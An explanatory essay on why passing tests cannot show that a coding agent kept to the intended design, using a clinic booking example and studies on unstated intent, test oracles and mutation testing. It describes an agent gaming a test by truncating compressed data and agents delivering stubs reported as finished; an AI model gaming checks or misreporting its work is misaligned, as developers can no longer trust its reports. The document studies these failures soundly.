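# How passing tests and working software can hide a coding agent's departures from the intended design

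## Coding agents, tests and the other checks on finished software

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands with little human help. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside GitHub Copilot. Earlier AI programming tools suggested the next line or block while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as tracing a bug or adding a feature to an existing program, and returns the finished work for someone to accept or reject.

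The quickest way to judge finished software is an outcome check, which looks only at results, such as whether the software builds, passes its tests or works in a demonstration. Software can pass all these checks and still not be what the person asked for. The intended design is what the person in charge wants the software to do and how they want it built, whether they wrote it down or took it for granted. A departure is any point where the delivered software differs from that design.

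### From a request to a merged change

Suppose a veterinary clinic has a small booking website. Its developer asks a coding agent to make the site text each owner the day before an appointment, and to make sure the tests pass.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent use on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools, then searches each reply for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the call (after asking the user's permission, if the settings require that), adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. The loop stops when a reply marks the task as complete.

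For the clinic, the first calls would search the repository, which holds the project's files and their history of changes, for code that deals with appointments. The harness also loads any context file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that gives standing instructions about the project. An agent starts every session with no memory of the system, as Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, so somebody has to supply whatever it can't learn from the code. The agent then edits the code. If the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects the edit, its error messages go into the transcript and the model proposes another. Once the code compiles, the agent runs the tests, reads any failures, edits the code and runs the tests again. If the project has no test for reminders, the agent may write one, and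 then the same system has written both the code and the test used to check it.

When the agent finishes, it writes a short summary of its work. It may also commit the changes, which records them in the project's history, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the main version. Colleagues can comment on the pull request, and automatic checks run on it. If no problems remain, someone merges the change.

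Records of real use show the same cycle with more failed attempts. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a week of GitHub Copilot traces from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users in the United States. The agents' own loops, rather than users' messages, triggered 87% of the calls to the model. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's final answer. In about 30% of turns the agent mostly read code, and in about 20% it alternated between reading, editing and building. Another 9% were long retry loops, typically with 36 calls to the model. In one of these, the agent's steps included opening a file, running a build, asking for the errors, running a command that failed, asking for the errors again, editing, rebuilding and running another command. The traces contained no prompts or code, so they can't show whether users got the software they wanted.

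### What each check reports

A software test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. The test passes (green) if the two match and fails (red) if they don't. Programmers classify tests by how much of the software they run at once, and use other checks alongside them.

| Check | At the clinic | What a green result reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Gives one function an appointment on 10 March and expects a reminder date of 9 March | This one piece gave the expected answer for the inputs tried |
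| Integration test | Books an appointment and looks for a matching reminder in the database | These parts worked together as the test expected |
| End-to-end test | Drives the whole site as a customer would, from opening the page to receiving the reminder | This route through the software gave the expected result from start to finish, under test conditions |
| Build | Turns the source code into a program that can run | The tools met no error that stopped them producing the program |
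| Continuous integration | Repeats the build and the tests on a server whenever someone proposes a change | Every check on the project's list passed for this version of the code |
| Demonstration | The developer books a visit for an imaginary dog and watches for the message | The software did what the viewer hoped to see, on the path shown |

Continuous integration makes sure that nobody forgets to run the checks, but it adds no new kind of evidence and misses any problem the checks don't cover. A demonstration can add evidence because a person watching may notice a clumsy screen or a badly worded message that no test covers, but they see only one path through the software on one occasion.

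The clinic does not want to text reminders to real pet owners every time the tests run, so the developer replaces the phone company's messaging service, during tests only, with a mock, which is a fake that accepts each message and records its arrival. A stub is a placeholder for missing working code, and it returns a fixed or trivial answer. For instance, a stub for sending reminders might contact nobody and always return "sent". Programmers use both every day, and neither is a fault as long as the mock stays in the tests and somebody eventually replaces the stub.

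A dependency is outside code, usually a library or package, that the software needs to work. The clinic's site might use one to handle the switch to summer time, which is tedious to program and easy to get wrong. The architecture is how a system is divided into parts and which parts may use which. At the clinic, the web pages ask a booking module for appointments, and only the booking module touches the database. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 rules of this kind from the context files of open-source projects. One forbids code in a project's core folder from importing (loading and using) anything from its adapters folder. A build or an ordinary test won't detect violations of such a rule unless someone has written a check for it.

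### How common agents are, and how long they run

Agents often leave traces in a project, such as configuration files, context files or commit lines naming the agent as co-author. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 active GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had used an agent by 21 February 2026. The lower figure counts projects with a visible trace, and the upper one adds an allowance for projects that used agents without leaving any. Because a single trace is enough to count, the figures measure how many projects have tried agents, not how much code agents wrote. The sample also excludes private code, copies of other projects and anything with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 100 commits or 5,000 lines.

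Estimated adoption of coding agents has risen quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated it at 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. A rerun of the larger study in early April 2026 raised the range to 26.46%–32.89%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.83%–76.15% among 12,794 projects that began after August 2025. That last range probably overstates adoption in new software generally, because many of the young projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and a project a few months old will reach 100 commits more easily if an agent is writing them. Still, "about a quarter" now describes only older projects.

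Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Users are also giving it longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

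Coding agents usually work for about a minute without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of around 45 seconds in Claude Code. Liu and colleagues found a median of 63 seconds for Copilot, with one turn in ten running past six and a half minutes. Whole sessions last longer, but the agent spends most of that time waiting for the user. Anthropic also reported that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly as new users arrived. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software-analytics firm's Claude Code data, puts the top 0.1% at more than an hour.

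Some runs are much longer. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes giving the agent an empty repository and a written specification for a design tool, then letting it work uninterrupted for about 25 hours. It wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The developer calls the run an experiment and says the result is neither perfect nor ready for production.

Heavy delegation to agents is already routine at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though that total adds together agents running in parallel. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to later company figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour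 research tasks*, agents were finishing 35% of tasks of that length on their own by October, up from 13% in March.

### Why long runs favour checks on the outcome

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely they watched the other 91% of turns. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests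 one reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used an AI classifier to sort the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. So the agent makes most of the decisions about how the software is built, which the intended design covers along with what the software does.

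Someone who watches a coding agent closely can still miss some of what it does. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an academic's account of long days spent mostly with Claude Code, describes trying to keep out a crude text-matching technique except where it belonged. Reading each chunk of code as it appeared was not enough to tell the good uses from the bad. This is one person's experience with models from late 2025, and fewer people can watch that closely when they run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds never ran more than one at a time, although OpenAI gave Axios a much higher figure for parallel use, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

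Someone then has to review the finished changes. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an executive at the software company Gearset argues that if agents help a team produce forty changes instead of ten, the team may only have moved the backlog to review, and that having a human check every agent decision will not scale. Gearset has a commercial interest in automated release checks, but the point about volume is hard to dispute.

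Outcome checks fit this situation very well because they are easy to run, need nobody present, and take much the same time however long the agent worked. The developer behind the 25-hour run relied on them throughout. The specification defined "done" by a set of checks and a demonstration, and the agent had to run tests and other automatic checks after each milestone and fix any failure before going on. The written plan also set out the intended architecture, and a running log recorded decisions, so the checks were not the only safeguard. Researchers use similar signals. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a success as verified if a classifier labelled the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit.

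Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks that many people who report days of successful unattended work have been fooled by software that appears to work. Gorman, who trains software developers, looked into some of these claims. Where he was fairly sure that nobody had intervened, the agents had not done the work reliably. Mutation testing, which plants small errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them, usually pointed to a high chance that the code was broken without its owner realising. His evidence comes from cases he came across rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But according to TechRadar, OpenAI gives the same warning about its own research agents, that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes requiring substantial correction.

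In the clinic example, the developer returns from lunch to a pull request with a tidy summary and passing checks. The project builds, and the tests produce the results their author expected, whether the developer or the agent wrote them. Even so, messages may never reach an owner's phone, the agent may have swapped the messaging library, or the web pages may now read the database directly.

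## What an intended design contains and what counts as a departure

Suppose the veterinary clinic now wants to replace its small website with a full booking service. It has started offering video consultations, so some of its patients live in other time zones. Its developer asks a coding agent for a service that takes bookings, refunds cancelled ones through the clinic's real payment provider and sends reminders in each patient's time zone. The request also specifies how to build it. The service must store its data in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Only one layer of the code may access the database directly, and all other code must go through that layer. The agent may not add any packages. It returns the service with 40 passing tests.

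To check whether this is the service they wanted, the developer has to compare it with the intended design, and the request contains only part of that design.

### Four layers of intent

What the person in charge wants has roughly four layers. Stated behaviour is what the software should do according to the request, and stated constraints on construction are the request's requirements for how to build it. Unwritten conventions are habits the project follows that are not in the request. The purpose is the reason for wanting the software.

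| Layer | At the clinic | A departure that 40 green tests could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated behaviour | Cancelled bookings lead to refunds, and reminders follow each patient's time zone | The refund code returns "refunded" and moves no money |
| Stated constraints on construction | PostgreSQL, one layer touching the database, no new packages | A web page reads the database directly |
| Unwritten conventions | Staff mark a booking as cancelled and never delete it | Cancelling a booking erases the record |
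| Purpose | Fewer people miss their appointments | Reminders for video visits leave out the link |

Tests are better at checking stated behaviour than constraints on construction, because a service that stores its data in the wrong database can take bookings just as well. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) define requirements in terms of the information and processing that users need. They concede in a footnote that this is idealistic, and that real requirements often constrain the architecture, the design and even the implementation. In the clinic's request, "Refund through the real payment provider" likewise combines behaviour, since the money has to arrive, with construction, since it has to go by a particular route.

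An agent can often find traces of conventions. If the old website never deletes a booking, an agent that reads its code can infer that bookings should be kept, though perhaps not why (the clinic's accountant may need the records). The design's purpose may leave no trace in the code, yet it settles questions that the other layers leave open, such as whether a reminder for a video visit should include the link.

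### Why much of a design stays in people's heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

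His main example was a compiler. A second team wanted to extend the programming language slightly and run it on a different computer. The team had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the compiler's original programmers, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

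According to Naur, programmers' knowledge goes beyond their documents in at least three areas. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and what they decided to leave out. They can justify why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, they can see which existing feature it resembles and therefore where it belongs. If the clinic started offering grooming, its developer would know whether to treat a grooming session as a kind of consultation or more like a sale.

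Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are all correct if one looks only at the code and the program's behaviour. Some of those ways fit the program's theory and others are wholly inconsistent with it. Only a person who has the theory can tell which are which, so passing tests don't show that a change fits it.

Naur's evidence was a few cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. His strongest claim, that nobody could conceivably put a program's theory into words, goes well beyond that evidence. The compiler case also suggests that unwritten knowledge isn't the only problem, because the second team had documents that discussed the neglected facilities at length and still missed their significance. For coding agents, it is enough to make the weaker claim that people write down only part of a design and that reading that part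 doesn't guarantee understanding it.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies Naur's idea to teams that use AI. Storey uses "intent debt" to mean a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems could consult. One student team on Storey's entrepreneurship course added features quickly, and by week eight simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey argues that AI can make this worse because it accepts vague requests and fills the gaps with plausible-looking results that may not be what the person wanted.

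### Telling departures from bugs, free choices and gamed tests

The literal definition of a departure also covers ordinary bugs, but it helps to distinguish the two. A bug is a mistake in carrying out a plan, whereas a departure means that the code follows a different plan. Suppose the reminder code looks up the patient's time zone but gets the hour wrong on the day the clocks change. That is a bug, and fixing it doesn't change the design. If the code instead sends every reminder at nine o'clock clinic time, it may work exactly as the agent intended, but it isn't what the developer asked for. A missing feature is harder to classify because it could be an oversight or a decision. The finished code may not show which, but a record of how the agent worked might.

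An agent can surprise the developer without departing from the intended design. The clinic's request leaves open how to name the database tables and how to divide the booking code into functions, and the developer may not care. Perry and Wolf recommended a "principle of least constraint", under which an architect specifies only what is necessary at the level of the architecture. They also borrowed the distinction between load-bearing parts and decoration from buildings. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when auditing coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. They expect an agent to deliver any behaviour that the request states or implies, but not to copy incidental choices in the benchmark's reference solution.

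An agent may also depart from the design and report it. Suppose it couldn't log in to the payment provider and says in its summary that the refund function is a stub that moves no money. The service still isn't what the developer asked for, but the developer can supply the login, accept the stub for now or reject the work. If the agent lists refunds as finished, the departure is silent, whatever the reason for the omission. A vague disclosure such as "Some integrations are simplified" isn't much better, because it gives the developer no particular reason to check the refunds.

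Gaming a test means writing code to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, the software had to produce compressed snapshots of a program's state, and the official test for this only compared their length with a baseline. One agent's code passed by cutting the end off any compressed data that was too long, which made the file invalid.

A gamed test usually hides a departure, but most departures don't involve gaming. A service can legitimately pass 40 sound tests and still use the wrong database. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) also separates the two, setting gaming aside to study code that legitimately passes valid tests but violates the developer's unstated intent. The distinction can be less clear when an agent runs the tests repeatedly as it works. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can call its checker during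 development, a passing score doesn't mean it built what the user requested.

### Drift and erosion

Software can also depart from its design through many small changes. Perry and Wolf distinguished two ways this can happen to an architecture. Erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. Drift comes from insensitivity to it. Programmers may break no rule, but their additions ignore the system's form, which becomes less clear and harder to adapt. Drift also makes erosion more likely, because an unclear architecture is easier to violate. At the clinic, a web page that queries the database directly would be erosion. A second reminder module organised differently from the first might break no rule and still be drift.

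Later usage is looser. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) notes that people often use "architecture erosion" for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. For coding agents, "drift" needs a wider sense that covers departures of any kind that accumulate over many changes. This includes the outright violations that Perry and Wolf called erosion, and it extends beyond architecture to behaviour, dependencies, conventions and purpose. Someone reviewing a project after fifty agent-written changes needs to know how far it has moved from the intended design, however it got there. The wider sense is stricter in one respect: it requires accumulation, so a single page that bypasses the database layer is a departure but not yet drift.

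### Hard cases

If the developer had named a library for sending text messages and the agent had used a faster, better maintained one, that would still be a departure. The developer may have picked the named library for its licence, or because the clinic's other software uses it, and the agent can't weigh reasons that nobody wrote down. The developer can consider the replacement's quality when deciding whether to keep it. If the request had said "something like" that library, the agent would have been free to choose another.

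A written rule can also be unclear because the existing code already breaks it. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that this was true of 33 of their 184 context-file rules, or 18%, on the day each rule was written. One rule forbids business code from importing a standard package for handling JSON, a common data format, although the code already imported it in 107 places. In the examples Ghimire and Damian inspected, such rules seemed to describe the architecture that a team wanted, often because it was moving away from an old library. They suggest that a human newcomer who noticed the contradiction would ask a colleague, whereas an agent has only the two conflicting signals. An agent that adds another import follows the existing code but breaks the rule. The rule should take priority because it records what the team wants, but the agent is much less to blame if the file never mentions that a change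 is under way.

Some requirements can't all be met at once. If the payment provider accepted refunds only through its own package, the agent couldn't both use the provider and add no packages, so any service it returned would depart from the design. The fault would lie in the request, but the agent could still stop and ask, or break one condition and report which. If it broke one without saying so, it would be making a decision that belonged to the developer.

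A change that the developer would have approved if asked is harder to classify. Predictions of approval have to count for something, because nobody wants a question about every detail, and the only way to work out what an unwritten convention requires is to consider what the developer would have said about it. But if predicted approval always counted as approval, an agent could excuse any departure by predicting a yes, and the developer, never having been asked, couldn't correct a wrong prediction. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent rely on these predictions where the developer has said nothing, but not to override what the developer has stated. The agent may assume, for example, that reminders for video visits should include the link. But if it replaces PostgreSQL with a simpler database, the result is a departure until the developer agrees to it, however likely that agreement is.

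People also form intentions after seeing a result. Naur noted that using a program inspires ideas for further services it ought to provide. If the vet looks at the finished calendar and decides that emergencies should appear in red, that is a new wish, not a departure from what she intended. If the service sends a reminder for a cat that died last month, that is a departure, because she would have objected to it at any time. It is often hard to tell whether the vet means an old intention or a new one when she says "that's not what I meant". Anything recorded before delivery, such as the request itself or an earlier complaint, is better evidence than her memory of what she wanted.

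### An attempt to measure violations of unstated intent

Haing and colleagues tried to put a number on unstated intent. They took 49 small problems from HumanEval+, a public set of programming exercises, and wrote a full version of each request. Then they removed some of the requirements and turned each one into a hidden test. A separate visible test, the stated test, covered only what the shortened request still asked for. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, each wrote five solutions per problem without seeing the full request or the hidden tests. For each problem, the intent violation rate is:

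*intent violation rate = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test) ÷ (solutions that pass the stated test)*

If all five solutions pass the stated test and two of them fail a hidden one, the rate is 40%. The overall figure averages these rates across problems with at least one solution that passed the stated test, which left 47 problems for Claude and 46 for GPT-4.1.

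Claude's solutions passed the stated test 94.3% of the time and had an average violation rate of 54.5% (95% confidence interval 40.4% to 68.1%). GPT-4.1's solutions passed 92.7% of the time and had an average violation rate of 63.5% (50.0% to 76.5%). The intervals are wide because there were so few problems, so the results don't show that either model is worse.

One of the original exercises is to return the sorted unique elements of a list, and the shortened version omits the sorting requirement. The stated test uses a list already in order (-2, 4, 4, 6, 6), with expected output -2, 4, 6. The hidden test uses a jumbled list and requires the output in ascending order. For both models, every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden one. Another problem, finding the prime factors of a number, also has an unstated requirement for ascending order, but all ten solutions passed both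 tests because the standard method produces the factors in that order. So passing a hidden test doesn't show that the model recognised the requirement.

One can object that a hidden requirement is only a guess about what somebody intended. A person who asks for the unique elements of a list may not care about their order. Some other requirements look more like instructions that someone forgot to send than intentions that a good programmer should have guessed. One request is for a sorted copy of a list, and the hidden requirement is to sort in descending order if the first and last numbers add up to an even number. Another is to swap upper and lower case, with a hidden rule that text without any letters should come back reversed. No ordinary convention would lead a reader to either rule, and all the solutions from both models failed.

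Yao and colleagues judge whether an unstated requirement is fair by checking whether the models they tested tend to meet it without being told. If more than half of the models mostly skip it, they blame the prompt and not the agent. In one task, users could send output to a file by giving its name after a colon, but the prompt was unclear about file names that contained a colon themselves. The reference solution handled such names and many of the agents' solutions didn't, which Yao and colleagues classed as a defect of the prompt.

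The same rule would probably excuse many of the violations in DevIntent. In 25 problems, every solution from either model that passed the stated test broke at least one hidden requirement. Haing and colleagues take this kind of consistency as evidence that the violations are systematic rather than random. That seems right, but we would also expect such consistency if no reader could have worked out the requirement. Yao and colleagues caution that a widely skipped requirement isn't necessarily unclear, since agents may recognise it and leave it out, or several models may share a misreading. We can't tell from the violation rate which of these explanations is correct.

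Haing and colleagues accept much of this. The intentions reflect a single annotator's judgement, and they call any measure of intent "inherently normative" and offer theirs as a relative diagnostic. They tested only two models, on a small set of self-contained Python functions. They also checked the 49 problems and corrected faults in 11. In some of these, the stated test included a requirement that was meant to be hidden, so even for short functions it was hard to keep track of what the request had and hadn't said.

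Neither model was working as a coding agent. Each wrote one function at a time, with no repository to search for conventions and nobody to ask. A real project would offer more clues about what its developers want, but also many more unwritten requirements to miss, so the rates could be higher or lower there. Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by using rules that a team has enforced, such as design rules drawn from its code reviews.

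## Why passing tests cannot show that the design was kept

The clinic's developer has a booking service with 40 passing tests and wants to know whether the agent kept to the intended design. The passes are some evidence that it did, but they can't establish it, and better tests would only partly help. The argument runs as follows:

1. A passing test shows that the software gave the result the test's author expected, for the inputs tried, under the conditions of the test.
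2. If one version of the software keeps the design, another departs from it, and both would pass, then a pass can't tell the developer which one the agent delivered.
3. For almost any realistic design and set of tests, such a pair of versions exists.
4. So passing the tests doesn't show that the agent kept the design.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends on premise 3. Four gaps between tests and designs support it, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Tests try only some of the possible inputs, some properties of a design don't show up in behaviour, and test conditions differ from real ones. The agent may also have written both the code and the tests, so that one misunderstanding affects both.

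### Inputs that no test tries

If appointments can start at any quarter-hour of the year and the clinic's patients live in ten time zones, a single reminder has about 350,000 possible combinations of start time and time zone, before anyone cancels or moves a booking. Forty tests that each try one combination leave nearly all of them unchecked. The risk is smaller than this makes it seem, because most combinations run through the same few lines of code, and a good tester picks cases likely to cause trouble, such as the night the clocks change. Testing more inputs reduces the risk further.

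Tests of single features can miss failures that appear when features are combined. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features, such as a database query that joins, groups and filters at once. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their worst shortfalls (the 90th percentile) on the hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

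### Two versions with identical behaviour

The clinic's website has a page that lists an owner's upcoming appointments. The page gets its data from an endpoint, which is an address the page can call plus the code that answers the call. The agent could have written that code in either of two ways:

```python
# Version A: goes through the permitted layer
def upcoming(owner_id):
    return booking_layer.upcoming_for(owner_id)

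# Version B: queries the database directly
def upcoming(owner_id):
    return database.query(UPCOMING_SQL, owner_id)
```

The function `upcoming_for`, in the permitted layer, contains only the same database query that version B makes outside that layer. Version B therefore breaks the developer's rule that only one layer may access the database, while version A follows it.

For any request *x* and database state *s*, version A passes the request to the layer, which runs the query and returns the rows. Version B runs the same query on the same data and returns the same rows, so *A(x, s) = B(x, s)*. Neither version changes the data, so the database is in the same state for the next request, and the responses match for any sequence of requests. A test of responses is a rule *T* that turns responses into a pass or a fail. Because the responses are identical, *T(A(x, s)) = T(B(x, s))*, and both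 versions pass or both fail. This holds for every possible *T*, so adding more tests of responses can't distinguish the two versions.

The proof covers only tests of responses, but a test can check other things. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research on how to judge test results, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) include anything observable about a running system, such as the time it takes and the power it uses. The developer could replace the booking layer with a mock and fail any endpoint that didn't call it. That would catch version B, but by checking the structure of the code, and somebody would have to think of the rule and write the test for each endpoint. Reading the code and listing which files use the database is usually simpler.

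A difference that no user can see still matters to the developer because it can affect later changes. Suppose the clinic decides that appointments for pets that have died should disappear from every list. The developer adds that condition to the booking layer, which is supposed to contain all the queries. Version A follows the new rule immediately, while version B still lists a check-up for a cat that has died. The developer wanted the layer for changes like this one, but a test of responses could not have detected the difference on the day of delivery.

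Tests can also miss departures from other parts of the clinic's request. An extra package may have an unsuitable licence without affecting any response. A second copy of the refund code may work until someone corrects only one copy.

### Test conditions and real conditions

Tests usually run on a developer's computer or a spare server, with invented data and mocks in place of outside services. A mock payment provider might accept every refund, while the real provider refuses refunds on payments more than six months old. The test database might hold 20 bookings when the real one holds 200,000.

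Barr and colleagues count a system's configuration, platform and database contents, as well as the inputs a tester types in, among the stimuli that can affect its behaviour. On that view, unrealistic conditions are another kind of untried input. In practice, it helps to distinguish unrealistic conditions from other untried inputs, because a developer can add thousands of tests that all run on the same spare server under the same unrealistic conditions. Testing on a closer copy of the real system makes the conditions more realistic, but never completely so, because tests should not charge real customers.

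### One author for the code and the tests

The developer asked for refunds on cancelled bookings. Suppose the agent takes this to mean only bookings that owners cancel, but the developer also meant bookings that the clinic cancels because a vet is ill. The agent writes code that refunds only owners who cancel. It then writes one test in which an owner cancels and gets the money back, and another in which the clinic cancels and keeps the payment. Both tests pass, but a service that gave refunds in both cases, as the developer intended, would fail the second test.

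More tests from the same agent wouldn't help, because they would follow the same reading of the request. People who test their own code have this problem too, and they usually address it by involving somebody else. Barr and colleagues describe a strong form of this remedy called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program, perhaps written by a different team or in a different language, whose outputs testers can compare with the original's. This only works if the second version is independent. A fresh session of the same model doesn't see the first session's reasoning, but it may still read an ambiguous sentence the same way. Even different models may share a misreading, as Yao and colleagues cautioned about unstated requirements.

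### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed result is correct. In most of the clinic's tests, the oracle is an expected value that the agent wrote. Finding a trustworthy oracle is called the test oracle problem, and Barr and colleagues argue that it holds back automated testing more than finding inputs does. A computer can generate thousands of inputs, but the correct output for each still has to be determined.

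Barr and colleagues define two kinds of reliability by comparing a real oracle, *D*, with an imaginary one, *G*, that always gives the right answer. For any observed behaviour *a*:

- *D* is sound if *D(a) ⇒ G(a)*, so everything it accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a) ⇒ D(a)*, so it accepts everything that is correct.

A test oracle, the check that decides whether a program behaved correctly, generally can't accept all correct behavior and also reject all incorrect behavior. The agent's test of clinic cancellations fails in both ways, since it accepts a service that wrongly keeps the owner's money and rejects one that correctly returns it.

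The survey sorts automated oracles by their source of information. Some rely on a formal specification, which few projects have. Others rely on documents, earlier runs or a previous version of the program. The simplest detect only obvious faults, such as a crash. If none of these is adequate, the last resort is a person, who may know about informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. Those include the clinic's unwritten conventions and the purpose of its software, which the tests cover only if somebody who knows them adds them.

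A better oracle would correct the mistake about refunds, but it wouldn't help with the endpoint. Version B's responses are correct, so even an oracle that judged responses perfectly would accept them.

### What mutation testing adds

Mutation testing, which Gorman cites in doubting claims of successful unattended work, gives the tests a score. A tool makes many copies of the program and puts one error in each, perhaps by changing a plus to a minus or deleting a line. Each altered copy is a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant and counts how many of them cause at least one test to fail, which programmers call killing the mutant:

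*mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original*

At the clinic, one mutant might lack the line that sends a refund request to the payment provider. If all 40 tests still pass, none of them depends on that request, and the developer has found a serious weakness in the tests. Mutation testing is therefore a good way to find inputs and results that the tests don't cover. But it can only alter code that exists, so if the agent never wrote any code for video visits, the missing feature doesn't lower the score.

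Mutation testing leaves the other gaps open. Changing the endpoint from version A to version B would also count as a mutant, but no test that checks only responses could detect it. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and try to leave it out of the score because it behaves like the original, but someone who cares about the booking layer would want to know about that change. The mutants also run under the same test conditions as the original, so a high score doesn't show how the code behaves with the real payment provider.

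A misunderstanding can even raise the mutation score. One mutant of the agent's refund code might happen to refund bookings that the clinic cancels, which is what the developer wanted. The agent's test would fail on that mutant, and the tool would count the failure as a success for the tests.

### What each check can detect

Four departures at the clinic show how the usual checks differ. A structural check reads the code without running it, for instance to find which files import the database library.

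| Check | Refund code that moves no money | Page that queries the database directly | Package the developer forbade | No refund when the clinic cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | No | Only if the build tools enforce the boundary | No, provided the package installs | No |
| Unit test | Only if it checks for a request to the provider | No, unless it watches for calls to the layer | No | Only if its author understood the rule |
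| End-to-end test | Yes, if it uses the provider's trial system and checks the balance | No | No | Only if its author understood the rule |
| Demonstration | Only if someone checks that the money arrived | No | No | Yes, if someone who knows the rule tries this case |
| Structural check | Only if it looks for functions that return fixed answers | Yes, if someone has written the rule down | Yes | No |

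A structural check covers all the code it reads, including parts that no test runs. But a program can assemble a module's name and load the module while it is running, which a simple search of the imports would miss. A service could also satisfy every structural rule and still send its reminders to the wrong people.

### How much a pass is worth

Tests can still be evidence about the design, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is. Write *K* for "the agent kept the design". The probability of *K* after a pass is:

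*P(K | pass) = P(pass | K) × P(K) ÷ [P(pass | K) × P(K) + P(pass | not K) × P(not K)]*

Suppose that 60% of an agent's deliveries keep the design, and that 90% of those pass the tests, as do 85% of the rest. Out of 100 deliveries, 60 keep the design and 54 of them pass. The other 40 depart from it and 34 of them pass. So 54 of the 88 passing deliveries keep the design, and a pass raises the probability that the design was kept from 60% to only about 61%.

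Suppose 60 of 100 deliveries keep the design, and a structural check passes 95% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40. It passes 57 deliveries that keep the design and 8 that don't, so about 88% of the 65 that pass keep the design.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 1.06 for the tests and 4.75 for the structural check. A suite can be very hard to pass and still have a ratio close to 1 if what it checks has little to do with the design. Failing the structural check is also stronger evidence of a departure than failing the tests. With these figures, a delivery that fails the tests still has a 50% chance of having kept the design, while one that fails the structural check has a chance of about 9%.

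All these percentages are invented, and those for the structural check are generous. If half of the departures were faked features or misread requirements that broke no structural rule, the check might pass those as often as it passes sound work. It would then pass about 58% of all departures, and a pass would raise the probability that the design was kept only to about 71%. Researchers can check the figures for the tests by measuring test results and design compliance on the same pieces of work.

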